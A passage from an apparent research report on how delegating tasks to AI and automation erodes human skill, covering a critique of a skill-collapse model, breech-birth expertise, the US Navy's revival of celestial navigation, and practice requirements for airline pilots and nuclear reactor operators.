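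The second equation describes the decision to delegate. The further the AI's ability, K, exceeds human skill, the faster people hand over tasks, at a rate set by γ. People also copy each other, with a strength δ that multiplies D̄, the average level of delegation around them. As they delegate, they lose skill, which makes the AI look even better by comparison.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all their skill. To find out which happens, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.594 at a K of 0.85, where the fall was steepest, and 0.162 at 0.90. The researchers call this an enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises a population.

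Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI system's benchmark scores by those of human experts. On that measure, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in 2025. If the threshold is real, AI passed it years ago. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold follows from their equations and that nobody has observed it. Their main empirical test fits the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The average score in OECD member countries fell from 500 to 472 between 2003 and 2022. A gradual decline of that size cannot show whether skill would suddenly collapse, and it has many possible causes besides technology.

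The estimates of forgetting are weak too. For aviation, Park and colleagues take a finding that 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness in a simulator and treat it as a 38 percent loss of average skill. A failure rate can differ greatly from the average loss of skill. Suppose pilots' scores are spread evenly between 70 and 80 and the pass mark is 70. If every pilot loses 3.8 points, 38 percent of them fail, but the average score drops by only 5 percent. Entering 5 percent instead of 38 in the paper's formula makes the estimated rate of forgetting about nine times slower.

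### The practice mandate and the recovery time

Park and colleagues also simulated rules that make people do some of their work without AI. With K at 0.9, skill ended at 0.159 with no rule and at 0.305 with a rule covering 20 percent of tasks, or one day a week. That is 92 percent higher, but the simulated people had started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60 percent of their skill. Only a rule covering 40 percent of tasks kept skill above 0.5, the level the researchers treat as resilient, and it did so barely, at 0.528.

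Even those results are more favourable than the first equation implies. With the paper's baseline rates, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people have to do about 54 percent of tasks themselves to hold their skill steady at 0.5. If they do only 20 percent, their skill eventually falls below 0.01. The simulation seems to give better results because it assumes that AI covers only 70 percent of tasks, so people still practise on the rest. Neither equation includes that assumption. The model's one AI-free day a week is not a tested amount of practice.

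The claim that lost skill is practically irrecoverable does not hold in Park and colleagues' model, because learning in that model speeds up as skill returns. They put the recovery time at roughly 1/(αε), or 2,000 time steps, and write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The 2,000-step figure assumes that learning stays at its initial rate, which is its slowest.

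If people stop delegating, D is zero and the forgetting term disappears. The exact time to rise from one level of skill to another is then the change in ln[(H + ε)/(1 − H)] divided by α(1 + ε). Rising from 0 to 0.5 takes about 4.6/α, or 92 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report 77.8 steps, which matches a start from 0.01 instead of zero.

Recovery is faster than the loss. Under complete delegation, skill takes about 146 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.01, and about 105 to climb back once delegation ends. If the decline had lasted ten years, the recovery would last about seven, which is a long time for a hospital or a power grid to manage without competent staff.

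In the model, the loss is permanent only if people keep delegating. They have a strong incentive to do so, because the AI looks more attractive as their own skills decline. This warning is more useful than the one about forgetting. It suggests that an organisation that has lost a skill may be able to recover it but not choose to until a failure forces it to.

The other condition is that ε stays above zero. Park and colleagues interpret ε as the capacity to relearn, which in an institution depends on resources such as training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. AccComp had the software's manual and outside consultants. Without either, its accountants might have had to rediscover the method by trial and error. People first developed every skill without a teacher, so even that loss need not be permanent, but rediscovery can be slow and mistakes made along the way can be dangerous.

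### Breech birth after 2000

Delivering a breech baby, which lies bottom or feet first, through the vagina takes special skill. That skill became scarce before some people wanted it back, although an operation, not a machine, replaced it. In 2000 the Term Breech Trial reported on 2,088 women in 26 countries, whom researchers had randomly assigned to a planned caesarean or a planned vaginal birth. Death or serious early harm affected 1.6 percent of babies in the caesarean group and 5.0 percent in the vaginal birth group. Planned caesareans soon became the norm for breech babies in many countries.

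A later follow-up of some of the children, however, found no clear difference in deaths or developmental delay by the age of two. In 2001 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had advised against most planned vaginal breech births. In 2006 it said the choice should depend on the practitioner's experience, but it expected most doctors to go on preferring caesareans because expertise in vaginal breech delivery was diminishing.

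Permission to resume the practice thus depended on experience that fewer doctors had, and every planned caesarean removed a chance for a trainee to gain it. The trial's finding about early harm and the fear of lawsuits also still gave doctors and parents reasons to choose surgery. The change in guidance therefore does not show how many more vaginal births there would have been if enough doctors had kept up the skill.

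Many hospitals in France and Belgium also continued to plan vaginal breech births for carefully selected women, so experienced teachers remained. The small number of suitable births is a harder limit on bringing the skill back. Only about 3 or 4 percent of babies are breech at term, and not all of them are suitable for vaginal birth. Trainees can rehearse the movements on a mannequin, but a hospital that wants experienced practitioners has to wait for enough real births or send its staff to a hospital with more of them.

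## The US Navy's return to celestial navigation

The US Navy also let celestial navigation lapse and later wanted it back. This is the skill of working out a ship's position from the height of the Sun, Moon, planets or stars above the horizon. Sailors used it routinely until the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American network of navigation satellites, replaced it. The Navy began teaching it again in 2011, mainly because an enemy could jam or fake the satellite signals. Its ships still navigate by GPS every day, so the Navy has been building a fallback rather than reversing the delegation. The quality of that fallback depends on how well sailors can navigate after the training, and a few hours of lectures leave them far less capable than daily practice at sea would.

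### How the teaching stopped and started again

The Naval Academy, which trains future officers, taught celestial navigation for more than a century. By 1995 GPS could fix a position to within feet. A curriculum review that began in 1996 found the required course outdated, and in 1998 the Academy cut it and added lessons on computer navigation, according to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Some lessons continued until 2006, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement of the revival. The Navy ended all celestial training in the fleet the same year.

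Sailors had lost much of their incentive to stay in practice before that. In the mid-1990s the Navy stopped inspecting ships for celestial navigation and dropped it from the exams for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who specialise in navigation, a master chief recalled in Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*. Training time was also short because young officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, a complex electronic chart system, the Navy's head of training explained in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*. Such systems later became easier to use and needed less teaching.

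Training returned for ships' navigators in 2011 and for Academy students in the summer of 2015. Sources give different dates for enlisted sailors. In 2015, AP reported that their training would probably start the following autumn, while *Written in the Stars*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, dates its return to 2015. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) says that basic topics returned for junior officers and quartermasters in 2017.

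The gap was short enough that people trained before the gap could teach those who came after. The Bonhomme Richard's master chief, who had finished quartermaster school in 1991, was the only quartermaster aboard who had learned the method in a classroom, and he taught the others. The Naval Academy got teaching materials from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships and had never stopped teaching the subject. A longer gap would have been riskier. In the early 1980s, a retired captain set up a volunteer group to keep celestial navigators in touch in case of a national emergency. The group once had more than 500 members but disbanded in 2002 because, he said, the old navigators had died.

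### How a sextant gives a position

A sextant is a hand-held instrument that measures the angle between the horizon and an object in the sky. The navigator also needs an accurate clock and an almanac, which lists the positions of the Sun, Moon, planets and main stars for every hour of the year.

At any moment a star is directly overhead at one point on the Earth, which Kruse, in *Celestial Navigation*, calls its ground position. Somebody standing there sees the star at an altitude of 90 degrees. The altitude falls by one degree for every 60 nautical miles the observer moves away, so:

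distance in nautical miles = 60 × (90° − altitude)

In Kruse's illustration, the star Vega is 42°30.1′ above the horizon (′ marks minutes, or sixtieths of a degree). The observer must be somewhere on a circle centered on Vega's ground position, with a radius of about 2,850 nautical miles. A second star gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points, usually so far apart that the navigator knows which is right.

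These circles are too large to draw accurately on a working chart, so the navigator starts from an estimated position and calculates the altitude the star should have there. If the measured altitude is 5′ higher, the ship is 5 nautical miles closer to the star's ground position than the estimate. The navigator measures 5 miles from the estimated position toward the star and draws a short line there, at right angles to the star's direction. The ship is where the lines from two or three stars cross.

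A sight of the Sun at noon needs only addition and subtraction, because the Sun is then due north or south of the ship. Suppose a ship is sailing from Hawaii to California in mid-February, with the Sun to the south:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Sextant reading of the Sun's lower edge at its highest | 52°01.5′ |
| Correction for an eye 16 metres above the sea | −7.0′ |
| Correction for the Sun's radius and the bending of its light | +15.5′ |
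| True altitude of the Sun's centre | 52°10.0′ |
| Angle from the Sun's ground position (90° − altitude) | 37°50.0′ |
| Latitude of the ground position, from the almanac | 12°20.0′ south |
| **Ship's latitude (37°50.0′ − 12°20.0′)** | **25°30.0′ north** |

Navigators can work out a ship's longitude from the time at which the Sun is highest. The Sun's ground position moves west by 15 degrees an hour, and the Sun is on the ship's meridian when it reaches its highest point. If that happens at 21:34 Greenwich time, the almanac puts the Sun at 140° west, so the ship is at that longitude too. But the Sun seems to stop at its peak, which makes the exact moment hard to judge, and an error of one minute moves this ship's position by more than 13 nautical miles. Navigators get a better longitude from the stars, or from the Sun at other hours. Even then, a four-second timing error can shift the result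 by a nautical mile, so at Cal Poly, a Californian university, one cadet takes the sight while another records the time to the second.

### What that accuracy is good for

A skilled navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, an Academy instructor told AP. Another instructor, quoted in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, said the error could be several miles. Either accuracy is good enough in mid-ocean, where the nearest hazard may be hundreds of miles away, and for reaching a coast where the crew can switch to radar and landmarks. Both are far too rough for a narrow channel or a gap in a minefield. A sextant also can't replace the GPS time signal, which the US military uses to synchronise its operations.

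Celestial navigation would not have prevented every accident that its advocates mention. A 2017 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, cites several groundings to argue for teaching the fundamentals of navigation. In one of them, the minesweeper USS Guardian hit a Philippine reef in 2013, largely because its digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. A star sight would have given the crew a less precise position on the same faulty chart. The article also says that some electronic systems keep moving the ship's symbol along its last known course and speed after losing GPS. Celestial navigation is more useful in that case, because a sextant would expose the error once it had grown to several miles.

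### Five days without electronics

The best evidence of what a crew can do without electronic navigation comes from the USS Essex, a large amphibious assault ship. In February 2022 it sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego while its bridge team used no electronic navigation equipment. O'Donnell, who teaches the Navy's navigators, and Chlaupek, then the ship's navigator, ran the exercise and report in their article that it lasted five days. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* gives six.

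At the end of the first day, the ship was 5 nautical miles off its planned track. It stayed within 2 nautical miles of the track for the rest of the voyage. These distances include steering errors, so they do not measure the accuracy of any single fix.

The crew could take star sights only around dawn and dusk, when both the stars and the horizon are visible, so they routinely sailed for 12 hours at night without a fix. Clouds twice extended the interval beyond 15 hours. Steering one degree off course for 12 hours at 16 knots puts a ship nearly 3.5 nautical miles off its track, so the officers had to make small corrections and wait until morning to learn whether they had worked.

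The voyage also took a lot of expert labour. O'Donnell and Chlaupek were each on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the hand calculations took three to four hours a day. Chlaupek had trained the junior officers and quartermasters before the deployment and had them practise on earlier ocean crossings, checking their plots against GPS. A ship that lost its electronics in wartime would probably have neither this preparation nor a visiting instructor aboard. The Essex's combat information centre also kept GPS running and would have warned Chlaupek if the ship had strayed more than 10 nautical miles. The voyage therefore shows what a well-prepared team can achieve, but it is weak evidence of how an average ship would manage if it lost GPS without notice. The destroyer USS Porter made a similar Atlantic crossing in June 2023.

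### Familiarity, qualification and regular practice

A programme can familiarise people with how a skill works without qualifying them in it, since a qualification requires them to show an assessor, at least once, that they can do it. Skills decay, so a qualification soon loses much of its value unless people practise regularly enough to remain able to do the task.

When the Academy revived celestial navigation in 2015, it gave students three hours of theory, with slides, homework and tests, inside an existing navigation course. This made them familiar with the subject, but AP noted that they would not be skilled with sextants, and one student told HeraldNet that learning to use one could take a whole year of classes. Some got more experience at sea, where nearly 600 students trained each summer on the Academy's patrol craft and sailing boats. For comparison, Maritime Institute's *Celestial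 Navigation (Operational Level)*, a course for merchant officers, lasted three weeks in October 2026 and cost $3,500.

To qualify under Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *Cel Nav Project* (2017), merchant cadets had to turn out for the morning and evening stars on each training day, and an officer had to witness and initial every practice sight. Some Navy training has tested much less. DVIDS's *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* describes minesweeper sailors who had learned in navigation school by typing sextant readings they were given into STELLA, a program that does the mathematics. A sailor could pass that exercise without ever having held a sextant. STELLA works without satellites but still depends on a working computer.

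Regular practice has been the hardest part to restore. Coast Guard policy in 2017 required the largest classes of ship to stay proficient, yet the *Proceedings* article remarked that most sextants got more attention from annual property inventories than from watch officers. This was an officer's impression, not a count. The evidence from the Navy is somewhat better. Since 2015 its rules have required every ship to complete a full day's work of celestial navigation daily. O'Donnell has asked more than 1,000 students on the navigators' courses whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that celestial navigation was the first duty they dropped when paperwork piled up. The students are not a random sample of the fleet, but if ships were following the daily requirement, more of them should have done it at least once.

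### Where the Navy stands in 2026

The U.S. Navy's written requirements for celestial navigation are now demanding. The *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Quartermaster (QM)* (2026), updated in January, lists fixing a position by the stars and finding latitude from the noon Sun as core tasks for petty officers third class, the lowest petty officer grade. Petty officers first class, two grades higher, must be able to supervise a day's celestial navigation without GPS.

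The Navy has also lengthened its course for ships' navigators from five weeks in 2025 to seven, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. Students take noon sights with a sextant and learn the constellations in a planetarium, although much of the course covers radar, charts and electronic systems. Graduation and pass rates among enlisted students have risen by 17 percent, but those rates do not measure how many sights graduates take afterwards.

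The commander of the Navy's surface forces has ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation whenever they cross open ocean. Some do. A photograph in DVIDS's *Watch standers aboard the USS Gonzalez (DDG 66)* shows a quartermaster on the destroyer taking a sight of the Sun in February 2026, during a major exercise before deployment. But the Navy already had a daily requirement that many navigators ignored, so another order is weak evidence that habits have changed. As a simple remedy, O'Donnell and Chlaupek propose that the navigator hand the captain the previous day's celestial worksheet with the noon report. The captain would then notice the first day somebody skipped the practice.

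### The dispute over merchant officers

Merchant officers learn celestial navigation partly because an international convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW, requires it. States may waive this requirement for certificates limited to voyages near the coast, under a rule reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Preparation of IMO/HTW 12* (2025). In 2007 Norway proposed removing the requirement altogether.

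The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is revising the convention. The list of issues in IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025) includes a proposal to modernise celestial training and another to delete every reference to it and to sextants. A separate item is to teach officers about jamming and faked signals. After a session in February 2026, *IMO Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 12)*, a summary by the ship classification company DNV, still listed the amount of celestial training needed as an open question.

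Some national authorities want to keep such skills. *Deck* (2023), the outcome of a British consultation on officer training, recommended that sextant use remain an essential skill. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government advised the maritime sector to practise alternatives to GPS.

The decision also matters to navies. The US Navy rebuilt its teaching of celestial navigation with help from a merchant academy that had never stopped teaching it. If the convention drops the subject, merchant academies will have less reason to teach it, and a navy that lets the skill lapse again may have fewer outsiders to learn from.

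### Whether a machine would be a better backup

An automated backup could avoid most of these difficulties. An inertial navigation system measures a ship's movements and turns and adds them up from a known starting point. It uses no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but its error grows with time. An automated star tracker can correct that error by photographing the stars and calculating the ship's position, without hours of manual arithmetic. *Navigation via space junk, magnetic fields, and gravity* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that Honeywell Aerospace is developing other systems that use the three references in the title.

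If the only worry is the loss of satellite signals, the objection is largely right. A good automated system gives positions more often and leaves the crew free for other work. Clouds can block a star tracker too, but the inertial system keeps working until they clear.

The first reply is that all these devices need power and working software. Arneson points out that electrical failures and worn equipment are more likely to cause trouble than a cyberattack. A sextant and paper tables have none of these weaknesses. But a ship with no electricity may be unable to steer, which would make knowing its position less useful. The manual method matters most when the engines and steering work but the navigation electronics have failed or the crew no longer trusts them. A battery-powered device that never connects to the ship's network would meet much of that need, if the crew trusted its software.

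O'Donnell's reply is more about the crew's judgement than about having a backup. O'Donnell told the Department of War that students who start with manual methods come to understand what the electronic system is doing and can tell when its display looks wrong. This fits the finding by Kessel and Wickens that people who had controlled a system themselves were better at noticing faults in it. But O'Donnell runs the course and offers no test results, and students might learn to question the display more easily by checking it against radar and landmarks. The Navy could test this by putting officers with and without celestial training in a bridge simulator, feeding both groups a false GPS position, and timing how long each takes to notice.

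## Required practice for pilots and reactor operators

US Navy rules require ships to practise celestial navigation every day, but many navigators skip it. An airline pilot or reactor operator who misses required practice must stop work until they have practised again under supervision. Pilots and operators both spend long hours watching automated systems and occasionally need to take control. The American rules for these jobs have been in force since the 1980s or earlier. They mainly prepare people for short takeovers, not for a reversal lasting months, but anyone who wants to make practice compulsory can learn from them.

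### Floors, advice and tests

A practice floor is a rule that sets a minimum amount of recent hands-on practice for anyone who may have to do a task. It must specify which activity counts, how much is required, over what period, and what happens to people who fall short. It differs from advice to practise, which has no minimum or penalty, and from a performance test, which measures how well someone does the task on the day, regardless of how much they have practised.

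Minimum practice requirements and tests catch different problems. A pilot may make every required landing badly, or may prepare hard for a yearly test, pass it, and be rusty six months later. Practice minimums are popular with regulators because inspectors can check them by counting.

### What airline pilots must do

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies mostly on advice to keep airline pilots flying by hand. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, reported that manual handling errors had increased and warned that pilots who always use the autopilot may become slower to recover an aircraft that has got into trouble. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) asked airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly entire departures and arrivals occasionally, and perhaps whole flights. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular,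 repeats that request and adds detailed guidance on training. The FAA lists the circular as active, but it has no legal force.

The European regulator also issued a bulletin on manual flying in 2013. The United States presented a draft of its circular to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, in ICAO's *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*.

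In 2017 and 2022, the FAA advised airlines against quotas for hand-flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night. It wants the captain to decide each time, after considering the weather, the traffic, the condition of the aircraft and how tired or experienced the crew is. That is sensible, since a pilot who is short of hours at the end of the month might hand-fly in poor conditions to meet a quota.

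Yet the FAA enforces its own quota for take-offs and landings. *Pilot qualification*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), bars airlines from using a pilot who has not made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft during the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, an experienced pilot who assesses others. These must include a take-off with a simulated engine failure, an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot can demand more before certifying that the pilot is proficient. The FAA last amended the rule in June 2024.

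This rule guarantees very little hand-flying, because it counts take-offs and landings without stating how much of each the pilot must fly by hand. Even a pilot who flew by hand for five minutes after each required take-off and five minutes before each required landing would do only half an hour in 90 days. By contrast, the equivalent rule for charter and commuter operators, in the eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, requires captains who carry passengers to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

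Some pilots struggle to make the required three landings in 90 days because long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest, but each flight has only one landing. If four pilots share the landings equally, each needs 12 flights to make three. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes renewing landings in a simulator as a routine chore for international relief pilots. The FAA also asks airlines to give these pilots regular time at the controls.

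Federal rules require airlines to train their pilots in hand-flown manoeuvres, including slow flight, recovery from a stall, flying with unreliable speed readings, and instrument departures and arrivals. They also require pilots to have made a few recent take-offs and landings. For the rest of an ordinary flight, manual flying is only recommended, and an airline's own policy may discourage it. The FAA cautions that policies that put too much emphasis on automation can weaken manual skills.

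The 2022 circular says pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight, which is a much more demanding goal than the three-landing minimum. This is close to the skill pilots would need if delegation were reversed, and three landings cannot show that a pilot has it. However, even very capable pilots could not restore normal service by hand, because some airspace procedures require the autopilot's precision.

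### What reactor operators must do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires far more practice, under conditions set out in the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. To remain active, the operator of a power reactor must work in that role for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter (56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of full-time work). Operators who fall short keep their licences but cannot use them until they complete 40 hours on shift under the direction of a qualified colleague. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and shift handover procedures. For research and other non-power reactors, the minimum is four hours a quarter, with six supervised hours for someone returning.

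The 56 hours provide limited practice in controlling a reactor, because operators mostly monitor the plant when it runs steadily at full power. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, monitoring did not prepare people to take control. The shift rule is better at keeping operators familiar with the plant's current condition, its procedures and their colleagues. The tour in the return requirement is probably meant to restore that familiarity.

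The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor operators to retrain continuously, in programmes of no more than two years each. Under the standard programme, operators must start up and shut down the reactor every year, control the water supply to the steam generators by hand, and manually change the reactor's power by at least 10 percent. Every year they also practise responding to losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam. Every two years they practise responding to a malfunction of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. A plant may replace this list with an NRC-approved programme based on a systematic analysis of the job.

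Senior operators can get credit for these exercises by directing someone else at the controls. This suits their normal role, but they can meet the requirement while practising coordination and judgement more than the task itself. If a plant relies on them to work the controls after taking a task back from AI, they may be less practised than it assumed.

Every operator must pass an operating test each year and a comprehensive written examination in each retraining programme. In the operating test, they must perform and explain a sample of the actions the job requires. The NRC can set the tests itself instead of accepting the plant's results.

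| Measure | Binding? | Minimum | If someone falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA advice on hand-flying | No | None | No penalty |
| Airline recent-experience rule | Yes | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Three more under a check pilot |
| Reactor shift rule | Yes | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 40 supervised hours on shift |
| Reactor operating test | Yes | One pass a year | The NRC may require retraining before a return to duty |

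### Which flying skills suffer

Counting take-offs and landings may be the wrong way to measure pilots' practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

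Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and without their earlier scores the study can't separate skills they had lost from skills they never had. But its result fits the general finding that thinking skills fade faster than physical ones, and it has influenced how people think about AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls the aviation research the best-established template for the effects of automation on skill. The FAA's 2022 circular gives some support from outside the simulator, citing accident and incident reports that show a pattern of weak cognitive skills leading to manual flying errors during abnormal events.

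But pilots do lose some of their skill at flying by hand when they don't practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites two studies that link this skill to recent practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots.

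These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because a pilot can keep an aircraft safely under control while flying it less precisely than they once did. They also support the idea of a practice floor that applies to veterans too, since total experience does not seem to protect people from losing skill. A captain with decades of flying but few recent landings may need practice more than a junior colleague who lands often on short routes.

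Comparisons between pilots with different amounts of practice do not establish how much hand-flying a regulator should require. Long-haul and short-haul pilots differ in more than how often they land, and pilots who enjoy hand-flying may both do more of it and be better at it. An airline could get firmer evidence by assigning similar pilots to different amounts of hand-flying for six months, then testing all of them on an unfamiliar scenario. Such a trial would supply the scientific support that the FAA wants before anyone sets a quota. It should test navigation and diagnosis as well as control, because control lasts longest without practice and a quota based on it alone might not preserve the other skills.

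### When airlines grounded their fleets

The pandemic groundings of 2020–21 stopped many pilots from flying at the same time. *Flying* magazine reports that airlines sent many domestic pilots to simulators to make the landings they needed to stay qualified, as relief pilots had long done. The rule allows a pilot to make all three take-offs and landings in an approved simulator.

A pilot could thus meet the minimum requirement without having flown a real aircraft for months. This helped airlines, which needed crews who could legally return to work when traffic recovered, but it did little to ensure that those crews were ready. Three landings give pilots almost no practice at dealing with controllers, changing weather or a busy airport, and little at the navigational thinking that Casner's pilots struggled with.

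The FAA's later circular recommends that airlines plan how pilots will regain manual proficiency after both short and long absences. For pilots away long enough to need requalification, it recommends simulator training in the fundamental skills, which include managing workload and solving problems as well as handling the aircraft. These recommendations are also only advice, and the binding minimum for a pilot whose recent experience has lapsed is still the three supervised take-offs and landings, in addition to any other training and checks already required of the airline's pilots.

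### The practice the regulator could not count

In 2016 the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation audited the FAA's handling of cockpit automation. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the audit found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, and three years after it began encouraging manual flight, it could not tell whether they were doing more of it.

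The FAA later prepared a survey of 324 respondents, taking about 20 minutes each, on what airlines and other operators had done about its 2017 alert. Such a survey can show which companies changed their policies, but pilots may rarely use even an excellent policy on hand-flying. Recorded flight data would be better evidence, because aircraft record when the autopilot is engaged. The FAA's circular already suggests that airlines use flight-data analysis programmes to check whether their manual flying policies work.

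The NRC has less of this problem because its rule sets a required minimum, which, unlike advice, gives people a reason to record their practice. An operator renewing a six-year licence must report roughly how many hours they have operated the plant, and the plant must certify that they have completed retraining.

Hours in a logbook are evidence only that practice took place. Suppose an airline doubles its pilots' hand-flying, but a year later they still lose track of their position without a map. The logbooks would show complete success, and the airline would have to test the pilots without the map to learn that they had done the wrong kind of practice.

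The FAA warns that test results may not reflect pilots' skill in other situations, because pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises well and have repeated them often. A pilot who has rehearsed an approach with one engine out many times may still handle a different emergency badly. The FAA suggests less predictable tests, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles away without automatic thrust, guidance from controllers, or the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer).

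Neither the airline rule nor the reactor rule bases its minimum on a measured rate of forgetting. An organisation that sets a minimum for some other task will probably have to start with a guess too. It can improve the guess by recording each person's practice, giving everyone varied tests without the AI system, and raising the minimum when people who only just meet it do badly. If people who practise twice as much do no better, the organisation should change the kind of practice before adding hours.

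### Practising with passengers aboard

Practicing hand-flying on passenger flights exposes passengers to some risk. The FAA credits automatic flight systems with improving safety, reducing workload and making flying more precise, so a passenger could reasonably ask why a pilot should turn them off when they are working.

Practice is worth the risk if it prevents more accidents when pilots have to take over unexpectedly than it causes on ordinary flights. Suppose, using invented figures, that pilots have to take over in an emergency on one flight in 100,000, and that regular practice cuts the chance of an accident then from 2 percent to 1 percent. Practice would prevent one accident in every 10 million flights. If pilots hand-fly one arrival in ten, those flights include a million hand-flown arrivals, so practice makes flying safer overall only if hand-flying causes less than one extra accident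 in those million arrivals.

Pilots can keep the added danger low by choosing when to practise flying by hand. In 2013 the FAA recommended practising during periods of low workload, and its later guidance lists hazards for the captain to weigh. On a clear morning with little traffic, the second pilot can watch closely and the autopilot is there as a backup. But practice in these conditions is less like the emergency it is meant to prepare for, because pilots are more likely to feel the loss of an autopilot in bad weather or after another system has failed.

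Simulators avoid the added danger of practicing on real equipment and can reproduce emergencies that nobody would create on purpose. Reactor operators need them because a plant can't cause a real loss of coolant for practice. The NRC allows operators to use a simulator for any exercise they don't perform at the plant, provided that the simulator behaves like the plant and has a similar layout of instruments and controls. If a plant uses its real control panel for an emergency exercise instead, operators can talk through their actions without touching the controls, so they practice making the decisions but not carrying them out.

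Simulators could replace most hand-flying on passenger flights if airlines were willing to pay for enough sessions. The argument for keeping some real practice is that simulator sessions are scripted and pilots arrive expecting trouble, whereas ordinary flights bring many small variations in wind, traffic and instructions. The FAA therefore recommends practice both in simulators and on real flights. When pilots use a simulator to meet the landing rule, the FAA also requires a qualified person in every crew position and forbids the instructor to save time by moving the simulated aircraft straight back to the start of an approach. These restrictions make each landing more realistic but reduce the number a crew can complete in an hour.

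Simulators are clearly the better place to practise dangerous manoeuvres. The better choice for ordinary approaches is less clear, and the studies by Casner, Ebbatson and Haslbeck don't settle it because none of them compared pilots who practised in simulators with pilots who practised on real flights.

### What the floors cost

A minimum practice requirement adds little work where people would be doing the job anyway. Suppose a nuclear plant staffs two operator positions around the clock in 12-hour shifts. In a 91-day quarter it has 364 shifts to fill. If each operator needs five shifts a quarter to stay active, that is enough for 72 operators, far more than the plant needs to fill the two positions. The plant has to distribute the shifts so that each operator gets at least five, but it doesn't have to add any.

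If AI did all the work, there would be no shifts to share out. The organisation would have to reserve some real work for people, or build exercises and pay staff to attend them. The reactor rule is therefore a much better model for jobs where people still sit at the controls than for jobs they have handed over completely.

Letting a reactor operator fall below the required minimum of practice costs the plant more than keeping the operator above it. An operator who has been away too long must work 40 hours under a colleague's direction before working independently again. The plant pays a week's wages for those hours, and the colleague has to give some attention to supervision.

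PRIA's *NRC Renews Nuclear License Paperwork*, a summary of a federal notice, gives an estimate of 171,299 hours a year for reporting and record-keeping under the operator-licensing rules, across 94 respondents. That averages about 1,800 hours each, or nearly one full-time employee. The estimate covers licence applications and other records as well as proof of practice, but excludes the much larger amount of time operators spend in training and on shift.

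### The reactor rules under revision

The NRC is reconsidering its licensing rules. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists a revision of the existing operator rules and two new sets of rules for future reactors, one of them for microreactors and other plants whose accidents would do less harm. In September the NRC published a broad proposal covering both existing and new plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. The article does not list a change to the shift minimum. The public had until November 9, 2026 to comment, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regs Get a Speedy Green Light for Reactor Reviews*.

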